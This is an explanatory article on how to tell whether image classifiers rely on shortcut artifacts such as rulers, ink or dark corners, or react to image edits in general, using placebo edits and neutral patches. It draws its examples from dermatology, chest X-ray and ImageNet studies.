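# Separating shortcut reliance from general sensitivity to edited images

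## What an edited-image test measures, and why its result is ambiguous

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels. Developers train a neural network to do this by adjusting it until its scores agree with the labels on a large collection of pictures. The network can learn to use any feature that helps it predict the labels, including features that a human expert would not accept as reasons. If most photographs of a disease come from one hospital, and the camera there leaves a mark in the corner, the mark helps to predict the disease, and the network is likely to learn to use it. Researchers call this shortcut learning. They often test for it by adding the suspect feature to pictures, or removing it, and measuring how much the score changes. They run the same kind of test on vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and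 reply in words, by comparing the answers or the probability of a particular answer.

The measurement is simple, but interpreting it is harder because the score can also change for reasons unrelated to the suspected feature.

### A ruler beside a mole

A classifier might take a close-up photograph of skin and return the probability that the spot in the middle is a melanoma. Dermatologists often lay a small ruler beside a spot when photographing it, to record its size. The ruler is an *artifact*, a visible feature that is not part of what the label describes. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) reports dark corners or borders in 9,187 of the 25,331 photographs in ISIC 2019, a public collection that many developers train on, as well as rulers in 3,445 and surgical ink in 621. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on fairer training for skin classifiers, lists dark corners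 and rulers among the cues that existing classifiers exploit.

An artifact becomes a *shortcut* when it predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. Other cues can be shortcuts too. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) mentions brain-disease models that rely on a participant's sex or recruitment site. Whether an artifact is a shortcut depends on how often it appears in each class. In *Global Saliency*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) collected skin photographs in which ink appeared in 58% of the melanoma images and 48% of the mole images, so ink weakly predicted the class. They also made a version of the collection in which ink appeared in 66% of the images of every class, so it was just as visible but did not predict the class.

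A shortcut in the data does not prove that the model uses it. *Shortcut reliance* is the part of the model's output that depends on the shortcut itself, and this is what the editing test is meant to find. To run the test, a researcher takes photographs of harmless moles with no ruler in them, pastes a ruler into a copy of each, and feeds both versions to the classifier. An image and its copy, differing by one deliberate edit, form an *edited pair*. The *prediction gap* is the difference in the model's output between the two:

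prediction gap = score(mole with pasted ruler) − score(same mole without it)

The researcher then averages the gap over all the moles. Both pictures show the same mole, so the correct diagnosis is the same and the gap should be close to zero.

Adding a scale bar to a photograph can greatly change a real classifier's output. *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercially available classifier on photographs of 107 moles and 23 melanomas, with and without scale bars from six manufacturers pasted on. Without the bars, the classifier correctly classified 87.9% of the moles as benign. With four of the six bars, that figure fell to between 0% and 43.9%, so at least one bar made the classifier label every mole a suspected melanoma. The other two bars caused no such drop. A model that had learned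 "ruler means melanoma" as a general rule would presumably have responded to all six, though it may have learned the rule only for the brands in its training photographs.

Both the sign and the size of the gap matter. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) reports that in skin image collections, rulers tend to appear with benign spots and black frames with malignant ones. A classifier that had learned this ruler pattern would give a lower melanoma score when a ruler was added, so a higher score would point to some other cause. Checking which way the correlation runs requires the training data, which is usually secret for a commercial product. The hypothetical case below assumes that rulers appeared beside melanomas more often than beside moles, so reliance on the ruler raises the score.

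### Three ways to get a gap

The most obvious explanation is that the model learned to associate rulers with melanoma during training, so the score rises because the pasted object is a ruler.

Another explanation is that the model reacts to the edit itself. A pasted strip has hard edges and casts no shadow, and the light on it does not match the light on the skin. The edited image is therefore *off-distribution*, meaning unlike the inputs on which the model was trained, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the behaviour of deep networks on such inputs as highly unpredictable. *General edit sensitivity* is the tendency of a model's output to change under an edit, whatever the edit contains. Winkler and colleagues also compared pasted rulers with real ones and found no statistically significant difference, but this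 does not rule out a reaction to off-distribution input, because a real ruler of an unfamiliar make is off-distribution too.

One early experiment incidentally provides a rough check on whether a score change reflects a shortcut or general sensitivity to edits. Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020), in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, pasted rulers, black frames and red circles onto 884 skin photographs. They chose the red circle because it occurs in none of the skin collections they considered, and a model cannot have learned to rely on an artifact absent from its training data, as Rane and colleagues point out about their own experiments. On benign spots, the ruler moved the score by an average of 1.23 percentage points and the red circle by 1.50. On malignant spots, the figures were 2.21 and 2.27. The ruler's effect therefore looks like this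 classifier's usual response to any pasted object, though without the circle for comparison it could have been mistaken for a weak ruler shortcut.

The black frame shifted predictions by an average of 32.04 points on benign spots and 30.77 on malignant ones. These shifts are about twenty times the circle's, which makes them hard to attribute to general sensitivity to edits, although a frame also changes far more of the picture than a circle does. Mikołajczyk and colleagues used a simpler rule, that the suspicion of bias is correct if inserting the artifact changes the average prediction a lot. That rule probably gives the right answer for the frame, but it doesn't define "a lot", and the circle's shift provides a baseline for judging that.

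The circle is an imperfect comparison. Mikołajczyk and colleagues suggest that it may resemble the dots and blobs that doctors look for in melanomas, in which case the model was responding to a false symptom. Pfau and colleagues suspected something similar of ink. In their photographs, ink was most common in actinic keratosis (76%) and basal cell carcinoma (74%), yet their classifier seemed to treat it as evidence for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis, a benign growth. They proposed that ink looks like skin pigment, and left the idea for later experiments to confirm. A response to this kind of resemblance is neither a learned shortcut nor a reaction to edits in general, but it can be mistaken for either.

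The remaining cause is that the pasted object covers part of the image. A ruler laid over the skin beside a mole hides skin that the model may have been using. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, blacked out the spot in every photograph and trained a network on what was left. It still reached an AUC above 73%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen benign spot, and guessing gives 50%. That network was using information in the surroundings, which is where a pasted ruler lands. How a region is blanked out can also distort a prediction, an effect known as missingness bias.

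Edits that remove an artifact have the same problem. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of a marketed classifier on photographs of 130 spots, taken before and after drawing on the skin with a surgical marker. The classifier labeled 84.1% of the moles benign without ink and 45.8% with it. When the ink was cropped out of the pictures, the share rose to 97.2%, 13 points above the figure for unmarked skin. Removing ink cannot explain those 13 points, because the unmarked photographs had none. They came from cropping, which also discards skin and enlarges the spot. Anyone who compared only the marked and cropped versions would have attributed the whole 51-point difference to the ink.

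### Three models with the same gap

Suppose that three classifiers go through the ruler test, and that each gives the plain moles an average score of 0.10 and the moles with a pasted ruler 0.40. The gap is 0.30 every time. Inside, the classifiers differ:

- The *ruler model* learned from its training photographs that rulers go with melanoma.
- The *strip model* learned nothing about rulers. Its score jumps whenever a hard-edged strip appears on the skin.
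- The *mixed model* does some of both.

Pasting rulers into more mole images would narrow the error bars around 0.30, but it would not show whether the model relies on rulers as a shortcut or is sensitive to edited images in general.

A *placebo edit* can separate shortcut reliance from general sensitivity to edits. It resembles the test edit as closely as possible but does not add or remove the artifact. Here it could be a blank strip with the ruler's size, colour, position and edges, but no tick marks or numbers.

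| Model | Plain mole | With ruler | Gap for ruler | With blank strip | Gap for blank strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler model | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Strip model | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Mixed model | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The ruler model ignores the blank strip. The strip model responds to it exactly as it did to the ruler, and the mixed model responds half as strongly. Subtracting the gap for the blank strip (the placebo) from the gap for the ruler gives the placebo-adjusted gap, an estimate of how much the ruler itself contributed.

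The blank strip also covers the same skin as the ruler, so a classifier that relied on that skin would produce the strip model's row in the table even if unusual edits did not affect it. This placebo separates the effect of the ruler itself from the other effects of pasting, but it can't separate the effect of an unusual edit from the effect of hiding skin.

The placebo's share of the effect has to be measured separately for each model and editing tool. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) edited photographs to test what vision-language models use when they answer questions such as whether a cellphone is present. On the two models where they ran placebo edits, the placebos moved the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did, so general edit sensitivity accounted for little of the raw gap. In the red-circle experiment, the stand-in moved the score slightly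 more than the ruler did.

### What goes wrong when the cause is unknown

A clinic that only wants reliable scores from an existing classifier doesn't need to know, up to a point, whether the classifier relies on a shortcut or is sensitive to edits in general. Winkler and colleagues advise dermatologists to keep scale bars out of photographs meant for a classifier, which is sound advice whether the classifier has learned about rulers or is thrown off by any strip. The advice offers less protection in the second case, because the classifier may also make errors when a photograph shows the edge of a sticking plaster.

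How a developer should repair the model depends on the cause. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022) tested a repair aimed specifically at rulers. They attached an extra classifier that detects, from the network's internal features, whether a photograph contains a ruler, and trained the network to make this classifier fail. To make sure there was something to repair, they had first skewed the training data by deleting benign photographs with rulers and duplicating malignant ones. The skewed network reached an AUC of 0.999 on plain photographs and 0.831 on the same photographs with rulers pasted in. The best repair raised the second figure to 0.958.

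Because they built the ruler shortcut into the data, it is reasonable to credit most of that recovery to reduced shortcut reliance. The remaining shortfall of 0.041 could be leftover reliance on rulers, which more unlearning might remove, or general edit sensitivity, which this method does not target. A blank strip would have helped distinguish the two, but they did not use one. In the strip model, the same repair would have no ruler association to erase, so the gap would stay at 0.30 and the developer might well conclude that the method was too weak.

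The opposite mistake is to count a repair as a success when it has only made the model less responsive to edits. *Targeted Data Augmentation* describes a repair that pastes rulers and frames into training photographs at random, so that they stop predicting the label. Afterwards, far fewer predictions switched when the same kinds of objects appeared in test photographs. For one network, the effect of frames shrank by a factor of 57. Some of this drop is surely the intended result, but the training also made pasted objects familiar, and familiarity alone would shrink the effect. A network could learn to discount only objects that look pasted, so that it responds little to pasted rulers but still raises its score for a real one with a shadow and a slight tilt.

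Comparisons between models have the same weakness. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, pasted two rulers onto 196 test photographs and compared their own classifier, which predicts the visual signs of melanoma separately, with a conventional one. Their classifier's output changed by 0.001 on average for one ruler and 0.018 for the other, against 0.006 and 0.032 for the conventional model, and they present this as robustness to artifacts. They had no placebo edit, so a network that responds less to every edit would have looked equally robust. They also averaged their classifier's several outputs into one number before the comparison, which by itself tends to shrink changes. They measured absolute change, which doesn't show whether a ruler raised or lowered the output.

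A repair to a vision-language model can also lower its rate of wrong answers by making it more likely to say "no" to any question. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) warns of this problem and of models that detect the edit itself instead of what it changed.

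## How an unusual edit changes a prediction by itself

The best-studied case of general sensitivity to edits is the response to a blanked-out region. Because of how most image classifiers process a picture, black pixels carry information. A researcher who covers a ruler in a photograph with a black rectangle, to test whether a classifier uses the ruler, may wrongly assume that they carry none.

### From a black rectangle to a wrong label

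A convolutional network processes a picture with small filters that slide across it. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels under it by learned weights and adds up the results. For example, a filter might subtract each pixel's brightness from that of its right-hand neighbour. On skin with a brightness of about 0.70, neighbouring pixels might differ by 0.02, so the filter returns about 0.02. Where the skin meets a black rectangle, it returns −0.70 at the left edge and 0.70 at the right edge, both 35 times as large in magnitude. The next layer needs a number for every position, so the network cannot mark the rectangle as missing.

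Later layers combine the responses of earlier layers into corners, textures and shapes, and the last layer adds up the evidence for each label. Black squares scattered over an image add long straight edges, right angles and uniform dark areas. If the network learned to associate those features with crossword puzzles, the score for "crossword puzzle" rises. A grey or speckled rectangle can also change the scores, because it too adds edges and a texture.

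Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that researchers came to treat black as neutral because, in a very simple model, an input of zero contributes nothing to the output. This reasoning fails when the network has bias terms, which make a filter's output nonzero even where every pixel is black, or when only part of the image is blank. The paper calls the resulting distortion missingness bias.

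### Removing patches from 10,000 photographs

To measure the bias, Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They tested both on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection of everyday pictures in 1,000 classes. They divided each photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them. For the ResNet, they painted the removed patches black. The transformer allowed a cleaner method, described below.

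When half of the patches were blacked out at random, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It labelled one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. Most of these objects have straight lines and right angles, as the pattern of black squares does.

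Lost content does not explain this well, because a network that had merely lost some evidence should still make a reasonable prediction from what remained. Using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, Jain and colleagues found that the ResNet's new predictions were largely unrelated to the picture once a quarter of it was black. They also removed patches in order of relevance, using a map of how strongly each part of the picture affects a ResNet-50. The predictions flipped quickly even when the least relevant patches went first. The map is approximate, so some of those patches may have mattered, but that would not explain why the network predicted mazes.

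Results were similar whether the patches were filled with the collection's average colour, a random colour or random speckle. Other convolutional networks also gave similar results. The bias shrank when the patches were very large. This fits an explanation based on edges, because squares 16 pixels wide have 3.5 times as much border as squares 56 pixels wide when they blank out the same total area. Blurring the patches also reduced the bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what a fully blurred picture showed, so blurring an artifact may not remove it completely.

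One experiment by Jain and colleagues closely resembles a test for shortcuts. They blacked out the people in 21,634 photographs and checked whether the networks still predicted the same other objects. The ResNet's predictions for those objects changed more often than the transformer's did. Jain and colleagues attribute the difference to missingness bias. Some of it could be real reliance, since a network might well use a person as evidence for a skateboard, and the experiment had no placebo edit to separate the two.

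### When the test cannot tell a good explanation from a random one

Missingness bias also affects tools that explain individual predictions. LIME, one of the best known, repeatedly removes random regions of a picture, which for a convolutional network means painting them over. It records the score each time and fits a linear model that gives each region a weight. The regions with the largest weights are the explanation.

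Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for each pair of colours. The explanations agreed hardly more than random ones would. They then ran an ablation test, which removes the regions that an explanation ranks highest and counts how many predictions flip. Removing regions ranked by a good explanation should flip predictions faster than removing them in random order. But the ResNet's predictions flipped at about the same rate whether the ranking came from the ResNet's own explanations, those of an identical network trained from another random start, those of the transformer, or a random ordering.

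The ablation test also blacks out regions, and the black squares changed predictions so easily that it hardly mattered which regions they covered. The result therefore does not show that LIME had found nothing. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports the same problem with tests that delete or blur pixels, which often fail to separate valid explanations from randomly generated ones.

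### Leaving patches out instead of painting them over

A vision transformer first cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers can process any number of tokens, so a researcher can remove a region by dropping its tokens instead of covering it with a black square.

With dropped tokens, ViT-S kept its original prediction on most pictures when large parts were missing, and its predictions stayed spread across the classes. When a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the original, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. The ablation test also worked on ViT-S, since ablating regions in the order ranked by its own LIME explanations changed its predictions faster than using the other three rankings.

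This comparison changed both the network and the way patches were removed. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues separate the two effects by painting patches black for the transformer as well. The transformer still showed much less bias than the ResNet, so part of the advantage comes from the transformer itself. Dropping tokens reduced the bias further, and *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) even treats discarded tokens as free of missingness bias. But dropping tokens only helps with edits that remove something, because a pasted ruler has to enter the computation as pixels.

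Jain and colleagues also retrained both networks on pictures with half of the patches removed at random. The ResNet then kept its predictions much better when parts of an image were blanked out, and the ablation test could distinguish its LIME explanations from random ones. The transformer with dropped tokens behaved much as before. The idea came from remove and retrain (ROAR), a test by Hooker and colleagues. Its drawback for shortcut testing is that the retrained ResNet is a different model and may not rely on the same features as the original.

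Vision-language models differ in how they react to blanked regions. *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (2025) masked parts of pictures and compared several models' answers and written reasoning. GPT-4o often changed its answer and sometimes declined to reason about the masked picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave stable answers but occasionally inserted random letters into its reasoning. A changed answer may be the right response if the mask hides what the question asks about. Random letters are a clearer sign that a model is reacting to the edit itself, since no missing content would justify them.

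### Where a prediction drifts depends on the model

In *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification*, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022) examined which wrong labels networks give to edited pictures. They cut photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, into a grid of 16 pieces and shuffled the pieces. Five copies of a network, each trained from a different random start, all tended to mislabel the shuffled pictures as trucks. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett attribute this to the strong horizontal and vertical edges between the pieces. When they removed the truck class and retrained, the networks tended to mislabel pictures with a rectangle over them as boats.

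They turned this into a measure called the data interference index. For each class, they count how many more wrong predictions it receives on edited pictures than on the originals. The index multiplies the dominant class's share of the total increase by the size of its own increase, averaged over the five copies:

index = average of (increase for dominant class ÷ total increase) × average increase for dominant class

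A high value means that the edit keeps pushing pictures into the same class. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's value was 2.82 on shuffled pictures and 0.09 on pictures with faint random noise. The value ranged from 0.26 to 1.27 across network designs trained the same way.

Training that protects against one edit may not protect against another. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett tested a network trained with CutMix, a method that pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another. Of four networks, it had the lowest index on shuffled pictures, at 0.31, but the highest on pictures with a black rectangle, at 2.20, compared with 1.25 for the ordinary network. Testing only on shuffled pictures would have made the CutMix network seem nearly immune to edits.

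Researchers also blank out parts of the input to sound classifiers in the same way. These classifiers receive a recording as a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time. In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) blanked out 1,100 recordings completely and ran them through three networks. When they filled the recordings with zeros, the top class was "Silence" for two networks and "Music" for the third. The "Music" network differed from one of the "Silence" networks only in that its training included blanked strips. When they filled each frequency with its average loudness, one network's top class was mains hum for 857 recordings.

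They also blanked the recordings partially. Each network gives 527 class scores, which define a point in 527-dimensional space. They drew a line from the point for the fully blanked recording to the point for the original. If blanking only took evidence away, the partly blanked recordings should fall near that line. Between 41% and 77% of the displacement was perpendicular to the line, and a researcher cannot see that part by following a single class score. For most combinations of network and fill, the perpendicular part kept roughly the same direction however much was blank. The direction was less stable in the network trained on blanked strips, which would make a fixed correction harder there.

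### How drift can imitate reliance or hide it

In a classifier with 1,000 classes, drift is often easy to spot because it can produce an absurd label, such as "crossword puzzle" for a flatworm. When a classifier chooses only between melanoma and benign, any drift raises the score for one of the two, so it looks like a medical judgment.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show this in a vision transformer that detects tumours in brain scans. When they painted patches black, the predictions skewed towards "healthy", even in scans where the tumour was still visible and the black patches covered only unimportant areas. They measure the skew by comparing how often the model predicts each class on clean and on blanked images:

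missingness bias = Σ q × ln(q / p)

Here p is a class's share of the predictions on clean images, q is its share on blanked images, and the sum runs over the classes. If a model classifies half of the clean scans and 90% of the blanked ones as healthy, and the rest as tumours, the bias is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the shares do not change, the bias is zero. Because the formula uses only these shares, it can miss changes that cancel out. If blanking flipped 100 scans from "tumour" to "healthy" and 100 others the opposite way, the bias would still be zero.

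Depending on its direction, the skew can make a shortcut test overstate or understate a model's reliance on a feature. Suppose some scans carry a printed marker that the model associates with tumours, and a researcher blacks it out. The tumour score should fall, and a skew towards "healthy" would lower it further, so the reliance would look stronger than it is. If the model instead associates the marker with healthy scans, blacking it out should raise the tumour score by, say, 0.20. A skew of 0.20 towards "healthy" would cancel the rise, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the marker.

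The drift can also differ between classes. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) points out that a fill value such as zero may match something the classifier associates with one class. An average over all test images could then hide opposite effects in different classes.

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett's main criticism of analyses based on distorted pictures is that the distortions also affect comparisons between models. In their example, two imaginary models separate cats from trucks. Model A recognizes cats only by their pointy ears, while model B uses the whole animal. If a researcher covers the ears with a large rectangle, model A fails because it has lost its only evidence. Model B may fail too, because the rectangle's edges look like a truck. Accuracy drops in both cases, so a researcher using the usual test would judge both models fragile.

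A common test for whether a network recognizes objects by shape or by texture provides a real example. The test shuffles the pieces of a picture, which destroys the overall shape, and treats any drop in accuracy as a sign that the network was using shape. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, an ordinary network got 13.5% of the shuffled pictures right, while a network trained on pictures mixed with irregular masks, a method called FMix, got 34.5%. The ordinary network therefore seemed to depend much more on shape. On a separate benchmark, where each picture has the shape of one object and the texture of another, the two networks matched the shape about equally often (10.6% and 10.4%). The ordinary network matched the texture more often (26.0% against 19.9%), which is the opposite of what the shuffling test suggested.

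Their proposed remedy for occlusion tests compares the gap between training and test accuracy before and after covering part of each picture:

iOcclusion = |(training accuracy − test accuracy) with covering ÷ (training accuracy − test accuracy) without it|

Replacing black patches with patches cut from other pictures barely changed this ratio, but it did change ordinary accuracy. The ratio is useful for ranking models by how well they handle covered objects. It doesn't show whether a model relies on a particular artifact, and computing it requires the training data.

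### Dark corners that the model had never seen

A skin classifier responded strongly to an artifact it had not seen in training. The round lens of a dermatoscope often leaves the corners of a photograph black. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional network from scratch on 5,512 photographs selected to have no dark corners, half of them melanomas. The network reached 82% accuracy on similar photographs. They then tested it on 4,124 photographs with real dark corners. Where the corners were large, it labelled almost everything melanoma, correctly classifying 99% of the melanomas but only 1% of the other spots.

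These were separate photographs, not edited pairs, so they may differ from the training pictures in other ways, such as the camera or the zoom. The study contains enough detail to check this. The table below shows the share of photographs classified as melanoma, calculated from the published detection rates for each class. Half of the photographs in each row are melanomas, so a perfect classifier would score 50% in every row.

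| Dark corners | Trained without corners | Same network, corners painted over | Trained with soft-edged artificial corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% of the picture | 82% | 80% | 73% |
| Small | 77% | 78% | 75% |
| Medium | 84% | 79% | 61% |
| Large | 99% | 61% | 30% |

The network labelled 82% of the photographs melanoma even where the dark corners were almost absent, and painting over the corners hardly changed that. Something else about the test photographs or the training set must explain most of this excess. One possible explanation is that Pewton and colleagues had too few melanomas without dark corners and added 220 from a second collection, apparently without adding benign spots from the same collection.

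The large corners have an effect of their own. When an algorithm filled them in from the surrounding pixels, the share of the same photographs labelled melanoma fell from 99% to 61%. A different filling algorithm brought it to 69%. Filling in is also an edit and may change some predictions by itself, but a drop of 30 to 38 points is hard to explain without the corners.

The network's training pictures had no dark corners, unless the selection let some through, so it cannot have learned to associate them with melanoma. Pewton and colleagues' main explanation is that melanomas are often dark brown or black, so a large black area resembles one. The network would then be applying a sensible feature to the wrong part of the picture. They also speculate that light leaking from the device leaves faint patterns in the corners, and that the network may pick up spurious correlations there. They ran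 no experiment to separate these explanations, such as testing pale corners of the same size.

Adding soft-edged artificial corners, which imitate real ones, to the training photographs changed the direction of the error. The retrained network labelled only 30% of the photographs with large corners as melanoma and missed 61% of the actual melanomas among them. When the added corners had hard edges, the network still labelled more than 90% of the photographs with large corners as melanoma. The test photographs and network design were the same each time, so the difference came from the training photographs.

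These results make the black-frame experiment by Mikołajczyk and colleagues harder to interpret. A learned shortcut is a plausible cause of the large shifts in predictions, but a network trained only on images without frames might also have shown large shifts.

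## Neutral patches and other placebo content

A *neutral patch* is a placebo pasted where the artifact would be and meant to carry no information about the label. Researchers have used blocks of flat colour, scrambled copies of the artifact, pieces of other photographs and unrelated objects. Depending on which they use, they can reach very different conclusions about the same model.

### What each kind of patch keeps

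Any patch can match the artifact's area, so that it hides the same amount of the picture. The common choices differ in how well they match the artifact's other properties.

| Patch | Border | Colours | Texture | Resemblance to an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | Sharp, but the contrast may differ | Lost | None | Usually none, but may look like a plaster |
| Artifact's average colour | Sharp or faint, depending on the background | Only the average kept | None | As for flat grey |
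| Artifact's pixels, shuffled | Sharp and speckled | All kept | Speckle | Lost |
| Random patch from another image | Varies from patch to patch | Different | Natural, but different | Depends on the patch |
| Harmless object of the same size | Kept if the outline matches | Kept if the researcher matches them | Partly kept | A different object |

A neutral patch can have much weaker edges than even a simple artifact. Suppose a ruler is a white strip with a brightness of 0.90, black tick marks with a brightness of 0.10 cover a fifth of it, and the surrounding skin has a brightness of 0.70. Along most of its border, the ruler is 0.20 brighter than the skin. Its average brightness is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74, so a strip painted in its average colour is only 0.04 brighter than the skin. A classifier that reacts to hard edges may respond to the ruler but barely to this strip, and the researcher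 would then wrongly attribute the difference to a ruler shortcut.

Shuffling the ruler's pixels scatters the same black and white values at random. About 32% of neighbouring pixel pairs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) would then differ by 0.80, creating a texture found on neither skin nor rulers. If the classifier reacts strongly to speckle, the placebo gap will be too large and the test will understate reliance on the ruler.

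A blank white strip avoids both problems, but it assumes that the classifier recognises rulers by their marks. If the classifier has instead learned to associate a long white rectangle with melanoma, the blank strip contains the shortcut, and subtracting the strip's effect removes the reliance that the researcher was trying to measure. However, a placebo that copies too little of the artifact leaves some general edit sensitivity in the result.

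A researcher can also test one property at a time. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) controls for the hard edges in shuffled pictures by taking two-pixel-wide lines from the borders between the shuffled pieces and laying them over the original picture. This adds a visible grid but leaves the content in place. Shuffling lowered performance more than the grid did, so the edges alone do not explain the drop. Edges can still determine which wrong label a network gives without causing most of the errors, so this result is compatible with Marcu and Prügel-Bennett's explanation of why networks mistake shuffled pictures for trucks. In the ruler test, a bare outline drawn on the skin would show the effect of the border while hiding very little skin.

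### Four kinds of patch on one car detector

In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 to decide whether a street photograph contains a car. They treated it as a black box, looking only at its answers. To find possible shortcuts, they trained a second network, a BagNet, which scores small squares of a picture separately and averages the scores. They collected squares that ranked in the top 1% as evidence for a car but contained no part of one. Many showed vegetation, buildings or objects such as trash cans.

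They then copied each of these squares to other places in the same photograph, one place at a time, and counted how often the black box switched to a wrong answer. They used a grid of 198 positions, including the square's original place. For comparison, they inserted three other kinds of patch: random squares without cars, the shortcut squares filled with their average colour, and the shortcut squares with their pixels shuffled.

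The table gives the number of positions at which each kind of patch flipped the black box's answer. The percentages, calculated from the published counts, show how much of the shortcut squares' effect each placebo reproduces.

| Patch | Mean positions flipped | Share of shortcut effect | Median positions flipped | Share of shortcut effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut square | 20.59 | 100% | 17.00 | 100% |
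| Random square | 11.86 | 58% | 7.00 | 41% |
| Average colour | 7.98 | 39% | 1.67 | 10% |
| Shuffled pixels | 5.27 | 26% | 1.25 | 7% |

Rosenzweig and colleagues conclude that edges and similar side effects produce a "base" effect, which is minor compared with the effect of intact shortcuts. The medians support this, since an average-coloured square typically flipped fewer than two positions and a shortcut square flipped 17. The means support it less well, because the altered squares reproduce between a quarter and two fifths of the effect. The gap between the means and medians suggests that a few altered squares flipped the answer in many positions. In those cases the edit itself may explain much of the result, and identifying them would require a separate comparison for each square.

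The two altered squares also measure the effect of edges imperfectly. Both keep the shortcut's average colour, so if the network uses that colour as evidence for a car, some of the "base" effect is shortcut reliance.

A random square, which is an ordinary piece of a street scene pasted in the wrong place, did more than half as much damage as a shortcut square. With random squares as the placebo, the part of the effect specific to the shortcut is 20.59 − 11.86 = 8.73 positions. With shuffled squares it is 15.32, which is 1.75 times as large. The figures differ because the comparison with random squares tests whether a shortcut square does more damage than an arbitrary piece of street, while the comparison with shuffled squares tests whether the arrangement of its pixels matters, beyond their colours and the pasting itself. A researcher who reports only one of these figures should say which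 placebo was used.

### A thousand random swaps

One random patch may be unusual, so it is safer to use many. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) studied networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In one of the two training sets, the X-rays with COVID-19 came from a collection assembled largely from scientific publications and websites, and those without it came from a single American hospital. X-rays usually carry a laterality marker, a letter or short text that shows which side of the body is which. Its style differed between the collections, so it predicted the diagnosis.

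The model's output is measured in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19. In the preprint's figures, swapping the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without lowered the log odds by 5.63 for the positive X-ray and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one. The predicted odds thus fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive X-ray and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one.

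As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size and calculated how unusual the marker's effect was:

p-value = (r + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

Here n is the number of random swaps, and r is the number that moved the output further in the same direction than the marker did. The reported p-values are 0.000999 for the positive X-ray and 0.005 for the negative one, so r was 0 and 4 respectively. If the networks had been reacting to any pasted rectangle, many random swaps should have moved the output as far as the marker did.

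Each of the four exceptions multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by more than a million, which a harmless patch should not do. The patches came from an X-ray with COVID-19, so they may have carried real signs of the disease. They may also have carried another feature of that collection, such as the brightness of the image's border, which other analyses in the study suggest is a likely shortcut. Such cues make the control stricter, because they make the marker's effect look less exceptional, but that effect still stood out.

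Random swaps also vary in location. Some cover parts of the lungs, while markers usually lie outside them, so the control mixes the effects of content and location. DeGrave and colleagues kept the location fixed in another test. They moved the shoulder region of a negative X-ray to the top corners of the image, where it tends to appear in X-rays with COVID-19, and the log odds rose by 6.57. Of 1,000 random patches moved to the same corners, four raised the log odds more (p = 0.005).

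These tests give strong evidence that the networks react to the markers and to the position of the shoulders, at least in the X-rays shown. They do not measure how strongly the networks rely on these artifacts, because a p-value only ranks the artifact among the placebos. To estimate that, a researcher would take the change caused by swapping the artifact and subtract the typical change caused by a random swap.

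### Why no patch is neutral in itself

A patch carries information about the label if something like it appeared more often with one class in the training data, whatever the researcher intended. For example, many skin photographs show coloured patches beside the spot. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports such patches in 9,209 (48%) of the 19,370 benign photographs in one version of the ISIC collection. A network trained on this collection learned to use the patches, and it classified benign photographs without them no better than chance.

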